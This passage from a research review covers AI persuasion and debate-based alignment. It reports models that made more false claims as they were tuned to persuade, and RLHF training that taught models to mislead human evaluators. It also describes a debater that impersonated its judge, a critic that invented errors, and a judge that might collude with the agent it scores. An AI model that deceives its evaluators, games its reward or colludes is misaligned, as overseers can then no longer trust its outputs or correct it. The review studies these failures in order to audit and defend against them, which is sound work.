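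Accuracy didn't clearly fall in every case. Selecting from 20 candidates made the commercial models more persuasive, and the share of accurate claims fell by only 0.30 points, well within the range of chance. Imitation training raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.89 points without making them less persuasive.

Other ways of making models persuasive came with much larger losses in accuracy. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI had changed the training between the two versions, but hasn't said how.

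The researchers think people are persuaded by the amount of information. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, including ones for storytelling, appeals to moral values and listening closely before arguing. The most persuasive prompt, an instruction to present new facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Across every condition in the study, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

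This explanation accounts for the effect of the prompts better than the effect of the scorer. Selection with the scorer added 1.15 claims, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Unless the first few claims in a conversation add far more points than later ones, the scorer must also have selected for something else, such as the relevance of claims to the listener's last message.

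The researchers also estimated the effects of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, then measured their actual effect. It averaged 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. The selected conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average across all conversations was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

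### Did the false claims persuade anyone?

False claims could have helped persuade people, or they could have been a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation and give two pieces of evidence for it.

The first is an experiment with Llama 3.1 405B. Some participants talked with a version that had the usual prompt to use information, and others with a version also told to fabricate it. The second version was 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or one extra false claim in every 40. A change that small would hardly affect anyone's opinion, even if false claims were very persuasive. The result does show that simply telling the model to lie did not make it more persuasive.

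The second is a regression that predicts the average change of opinion in each condition from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. If falsehoods had extra persuasive power, the coefficient on inaccurate claims should be positive, but it was never significantly so. In the third experiment, each accurate claim was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion, and each inaccurate claim with 0.30 points less than that, or almost nothing. This is a correlation across conditions that also differed in other ways, such as which model was used.

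If false claims are a by-product, a developer should be able to remove them without making the arguments much less persuasive. But the scorer can't remove them by itself, because its training data didn't record which claims were true.

### AI against debate champions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both much newer than the models in the 2025 study. The researchers prompted them to use information, the strategy that had worked best before, and do not describe using a learned scorer to choose replies. The results therefore show how persuasive the models are without a scorer selecting their replies.

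The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the ten policy issues, averaged eight hours of paid research, and could win cash bonuses. Members of the public each had a text conversation with either a debater or an AI model, and weren't told which. Compared with a control conversation, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

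The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points, although the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

The gap in persuasiveness disappeared when the researchers held the AI to roughly human message length and speed. The estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was then zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Before these limits, the AI had averaged 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters had written about 54 words and taken a minute and a half. With the limits, the number of claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

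Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims went with a similar gain. This fits the idea that the first few claims matter most. However, the number of claims can't be the only thing that matters. The coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, and the slowed-down AI needed more than twice as many to be equally persuasive.

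The new data also weaken the case that false claims don't persuade. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for the number of all claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. False claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones, whereas the 2025 regression suggested that they barely worked at all. This still fits the by-product explanation, because false claims did not work better.

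Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A preference model trained on these reactions would have almost no signal for distinguishing true claims from false ones.

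Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the same people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A scorer trained on ratings collected right after a conversation mostly predicts an effect that won't last. This matters to someone who wants to change minds, but less in debate, where the judge decides immediately.

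### When the answer is right or wrong

Most political opinions can't be marked as correct, so these experiments can measure the accuracy of the claims but not of the conclusion. Two older studies used questions with known answers, but both studied single chatbot responses rather than debates.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The preference model was trained on both human and AI judgments. For each of 266 common misconceptions stated by a user, it scored a well-written reply that agreed with the user and a reply that corrected the mistake. The agreeing reply scored higher 95% of the time when the correction was brief. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the correction usually scored higher, but the agreeing reply still scored higher 45%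 of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

The comparison with full explanations is better evidence that the model rewarded convincing agreement, because the comparison with brief corrections partly measures a preference for fuller answers. Later work, including *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found similar flaws in newer preference models.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model on such rewards affects people's judgments of its output. The models answered *QuALITY* questions and wrote short programs. A learned reward model scored the answers, and a few simple tests scored the programs. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct.

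Training made the outputs more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the story questions and 18.3 for the programs. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The programming result is especially relevant here because training produced convincing mistakes even though the reward came from an incomplete test rather than a model of human preferences.

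The models in that study are old and small, but the much stronger model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic in 2026 had the same problem.

### From conversations to debates

The most useful result for debate is that a preference model trained on human reactions can pick out text that persuades people in new conversations. Debate researchers have mostly had to assume this or test it on model judges. But they can't reuse most of the transcripts, which Hackenburg and colleagues withheld partly because transcripts labelled with persuasion outcomes could help someone train a more persuasive model.

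These conversations also differ from debates, where judges often say nothing until the end. The listener replies after every message, so a scorer trained on the conversations can learn to favour text that answers objections. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model, which suggests that answering the listener accounts for part of the effect. So some of what the scorer learned would be useless for choosing an opening speech.

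The advantage of making many claims should shrink in a debate, because both sides usually have the same word limit and neither benefits from typing faster. The closest test of this is the slowed-down AI, which lost its whole advantage over the debaters. But equal limits don't remove the incentive to fill a speech with claims. In the 2026 study, the AI's 294-word messages contained almost six claims each and its 55-word messages about two. At that rate, a 150-word speech might contain three or four. A false claim takes one sentence to make but may take several to refute, so an opponent with 150 words might properly refute only one or two.

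Neither study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much a rebuttal helps. The listeners could object, but they usually knew less about the subject than the model did and had no one to check its facts. Their failure to notice false claims shows that a judge needs help, but it doesn't show that a judge would ignore an opponent who pointed those claims out. Verified quotations would also block many of the made-up claims that persuaded people in the political conversations.

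The persuasion scores don't show how accurate a judge would be. A listener who moves from 45 to 55 on a political scale counts as ten points of persuasion whether the policy is good or bad. In a debate with a correct answer, the same movement could either correct the judge's verdict or make it wrong. Selection on the Llama models gave listeners more true claims and more false ones, and the opinion ratings don't show which would have mattered more to a judge looking for the right answer.

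## Detecting and limiting reward for persuasion alone

A developer who trains debaters to raise a preference score needs to check that judges still reach the right answers. The developer has to start with questions with known answers, such as those about the hidden stories, because otherwise there is no way to tell when people and the model are wrong.

### Comparing the model with people and with the truth

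For each debate, the auditor records the correct answer, the human verdict and the side that the model scores higher. Suppose people judge 320 of 400 debates correctly, and the model picks the same side as they do 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong:

| | Model agrees with people | Model disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are right | 288 | 32 | 320 |
| People are wrong | 72 | 8 | 80 |

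The model is right in the 288 debates where it agrees with a correct verdict and in the 8 where it disagrees with a wrong one. Its accuracy is therefore 296 debates out of 400, or 74%, compared with 80% for people. It also repeats 72 of their 80 mistakes. A developer who measured only agreement would see 90% and might conclude that the model was ready to use.

With 90% agreement, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It would be 70% if all 40 disagreements fell on debates that people judged correctly, and 90% if all 40 fell on debates that people misjudged.

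A model that was also 74% accurate, but whose mistakes were independent of people's, would repeat only about 21 of their 80 mistakes. Debaters trained on its score would therefore earn rewards for far fewer of the arguments that fool people.

The auditor needs many human mistakes to estimate the repeat rate well. The margin of error on the 90% rate is about 7 percentage points either way with 80 mistakes, and about 12 with 25, which is roughly the number in the story debates between people.

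Someone has to read the transcripts, not just count the mistakes, to learn why the judge made them. Elasky and colleagues sampled about 20 questions from each of four groups: right answers that the judge accepted or rejected, and wrong answers that it accepted or rejected. However, a language model read and labeled the transcripts, and no person checked its labels.

### Making the same change on both sides

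The Brown University group's swap test is more direct, because it gives each side the same rhetorical advantage in turn. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran this test on human judges. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had language models argue over which of two suspects was guilty. Then they rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways:

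- anchoring, which tries to fix the judge's view early
- extra length
- logical fallacies
- jargon

The instructions told the debaters to stick to the facts of the story. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

The researchers measured how far the changes moved judges towards the altered side. Judges picked the first speaker 67% of the time when the first speaker's speeches were the altered ones, and 50% of the time when the second speaker's were. Half the difference is the average shift:

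$$\Delta = \frac{0.67 - 0.50}{2} \approx 0.085$$

The published estimate, from unrounded data, is 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four kinds of change ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The size of the effect may not be typical, because the researchers kept only the altered debates that moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it.

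Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. Some of the gap could come from the second pair having harder mysteries.

A developer can run the same test on a preference model by measuring how much a change raises the log-odds of the altered side. Call the increase $g_R$ when the right side gets the change and $g_W$ when the wrong side does. The average of the two is the reward that doesn't depend on the truth, and half their difference is the part that does. Here are two invented results:

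| Change | $g_R$ | $g_W$ | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More jargon | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| One more quotation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Both changes are equally useful to a debater who doesn't know which side it will get, but only the quotation helps the judge much.

Human judges should see the same altered debates, to show whether jargon sways them too or only the model.

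### Tracking accuracy as optimisation increases

Training produces new kinds of argument, so the developer has to repeat the audit as optimisation increases, for example with the best of 1, 4 and 16 drafts or at regular points during training. Using the same questions each time makes a decline easier to detect. With a new set of 400 questions at each stage, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% would be 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

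How fast a judge's reliability falls may matter more than where it starts. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a weakened judge that also read Alice's rebuttal started out less reliable than the standard judge, which read only Bob's critique. But its reliability fell at a similar rate, and Alice ended up nearly as accurate as with the standard judge.

Their transcripts also contain warning signs that can be detected without knowing the correct answers. In the run without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500, but this is a less specific sign, because the weakened judge's evaluations got shorter in the runs with a critic too, where accuracy held up better.

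### Testing with a judge not used in training

If a debater has learned the quirks of one judge, its gains should shrink with a different judge. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters and consultants against a version of GPT-4-Turbo tuned on human verdicts, then had GPT-4o, which they had not tuned, judge the same models. Across the versions saved during training, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The researchers suggest that the debaters learned generally useful ways of arguing, while the consultants learned what worked on their particular judge.

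The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated because the consultants' win rates varied less during training than the debaters' did, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. Both judges were also OpenAI models and may share weaknesses. A trick that works on every judge would pass this test, so transfer is evidence that the arguments don't depend on one judge's quirks, but not that they are true.

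Khan and colleagues also measured accuracy with judges other than GPT-4-Turbo, the model that had scored the drafts. More persuasive debaters still made these judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, more accurate. None of these tests used people as the second judge, although people would be the most informative choice.

### Training the judge and checking its evidence

If the audit finds that the model rewards persuasion alone, one remedy is to train the judge on correct answers, which improved its accuracy in the 2023 Anthropic experiment. Another, which needs no training, is to put solved debates in the judge's prompt. Khan and colleagues found that up to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and further examples didn't help. Debates that human judges had misjudged worked no better as examples than other debates. Adding any examples made GPT-3.5-Turbo less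 accurate.

Judge training may be needed even when the critic is good. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train the critic, Bob, on a fixed set of Alice's solutions, and he learned to label them accurately as right or wrong. But when they rewarded him for convincing the untrained judge of the true verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent.

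A judge trained on the answers to story questions may also learn clues that don't apply elsewhere.

Giving judges verified quotations changes the evidence they see without changing the judges. Khan and colleagues compared debates with quotations only, arguments only, and both. Model judges were least accurate with arguments only, because debaters could lie more easily. They were most accurate with quotations only, so the prose around the quotations helped the wrong side more than the right one. As another audit, a developer could score each speech with and without its prose. If a wrong answer scores well only with the prose, its advantage probably comes from presentation.

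Labeling quotations as verified or unverified doesn't help if the judge ignores the labels, and the model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to. The detective debates also show that rhetoric can sway people even when both sides have been told to stick to the facts. Debaters would need other tools outside reading tasks, and Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

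### New human verdicts

Throughout training, the developer can have people judge the newest arguments and compare their verdicts with the model's predictions. A sample of 200 debates is enough to detect a large drop in agreement. If agreement falls from 90% to 80%, the new figure will be about 3.5 standard errors below the old one, compared with less than two for a sample of 50. The sample should include the highest-scoring arguments, since the debater will learn most from those.

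New verdicts still contain people's own errors. In the detective debates, only 30% of the judges who read an altered debate could say which side had been altered. Of those who could, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the other participants. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. Neither comparison shows that warning judges about rhetoric or pointing them to physical evidence would help, because more careful readers may already notice rhetoric and look for physical evidence. Liu and colleagues propose testing checklists on which judges rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before giving a verdict.

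Another option is to combine several people's verdicts. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of a weighted vote among human judges rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. That gain was only about three points larger than individual judges' gain, which is little evidence that voting itself added much.

### Using several scorers

Combining scorers improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) tested this with small language models that judged whether answers were correct. The best single judge scored 89.55%, and the best panel of three scored only 89.61% with three times the computation, because the best judges shared most of their mistakes.

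Carro and colleagues tested the proposal that diverse juries would make a judge's systematic errors harder to exploit. They likewise found no way of combining model judges that significantly improved accuracy, even with larger panels.

Asking one model several times can remove some of its random mistakes. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate three times at a raised temperature and took the majority vote, which improved accuracy by about 4 points. More votes didn't improve it further, and in consultancy, voting slightly lowered accuracy. A second scorer is probably more useful outside the training reward, where the debater can't learn to exploit it and the developer can use its disagreements with the first scorer to choose which debates to send to people.

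### Limiting the optimisation

Learned scores become less reliable under heavy optimisation, so a developer can stop optimising early. With best-of-N, this may sacrifice little persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo debaters became no more persuasive beyond 16 drafts, although the 32-draft version also used a higher temperature, which may have made it less persuasive.

Developers usually have no correct answers during training to show them when to stop. Kenton and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a critic, but only when they limited the length of its critiques. They expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. However, a 150-word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

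Other restrictions were less effective. When Alice had to write her solutions in numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Instructions to be honest had no lasting effect on Bob. When prompted to confirm correct solutions, he still got more reward for attacking them, and he ended up making the same petty objections as when prompted to argue against Alice.

The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training returned her accuracy to nearly its usual peak. But with the weakened judge, a Bob told to mislead kept inventing errors because the judge accepted them.

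### Discarding uncertain verdicts

A developer can also withhold the reward when the judge is unsure. Khan and colleagues tested this on people who read finished debates. When they discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

Before discarding, the judges were right 88% of the time. Out of 100 debates, the rule would keep 65, with about 4 wrong verdicts, and discard 35, with about 8. It removes two thirds of the mistakes but also discards about 27 correct verdicts, probably on the harder questions where the debaters most need training.

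Filtering by confidence works less well when the judges are overconfident models. In consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed low even on the verdicts it was most confident about. Training could also make the filter less reliable for human judges. Once debaters earn rewards only from confident judges, they have a reason to make judges confident in wrong answers, so the developer has to recheck the 94% figure on new arguments.

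### When nobody knows the answer

Some of these tests still work without correct answers. Measuring the shift towards an altered side requires only a record of which side the researchers altered, and comparing two judges requires only their verdicts. But the developer can no longer tell whether a change helps the right side more than the wrong one.

Logical consistency provides another check, which works without knowing the correct answer to the question being debated. Two copies of a model can't both have a 70% chance of beating each other, so if both give that estimate, together they are overconfident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) relied on this rule because its panel of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of decisions, and there were no expert verdicts to check them against. However, a scorer that always favours the longer argument would pass every such consistency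 test and still be useless.

The developer can also audit the model on similar questions that do have answers and assume that the results carry over, though it is uncertain how well they will. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning in subjective areas than in mathematics.

### Safety cases based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A simulated human judge decides the debates used to train the agent, so the safety case depends partly on a preference model of the kind audited here.

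For that judge, the researchers claim separately that people's systematic errors are limited and that the simulation's systematic errors in copying people are limited. These claims correspond to the two comparisons in the audit. If people are wrong in a share $h$ of debates and the model disagrees with them in a share $s$, the model is wrong in at most a share $h + s$. In the example with 400 debates, that limit is 20% + 10% = 30%, and the model's actual error rate is 26%.

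The researchers expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry about systematic ones, such as being swayed by arguments that play on emotion. They suggest running trial debates on questions with known answers and, where there are none, testing for known biases. But people may have biases that nobody has thought to test for, and it is unclear how small the errors must be. A capable judge model might also deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent, and an audit of ordinary verdicts might not reveal this.

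Repeating a check doesn't eliminate systematic error. In the proposed set-up, the agent writes a research paper, and the company uses it only if it passes several debates about its truth. If a false paper has an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, it passes five in a row about 0.03% of the time. But if one false paper in 50 exploits a weakness the judge has in every debate, at least 2% of false papers will pass, however many debates the company runs.

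The sketch limits the damage from such mistakes by keeping the agent in an offline data centre and continuing to train it during use. According to the sketch, probably no one can make a strong safety argument this way yet, and getting good human input is likely to be one of the hardest parts. One of its suggestions is to let debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment safety cases mostly justify a finished system at deployment. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. By that standard, the developer should audit the preference model before training any debater on it, and again whenever the debaters, judges or questions change.
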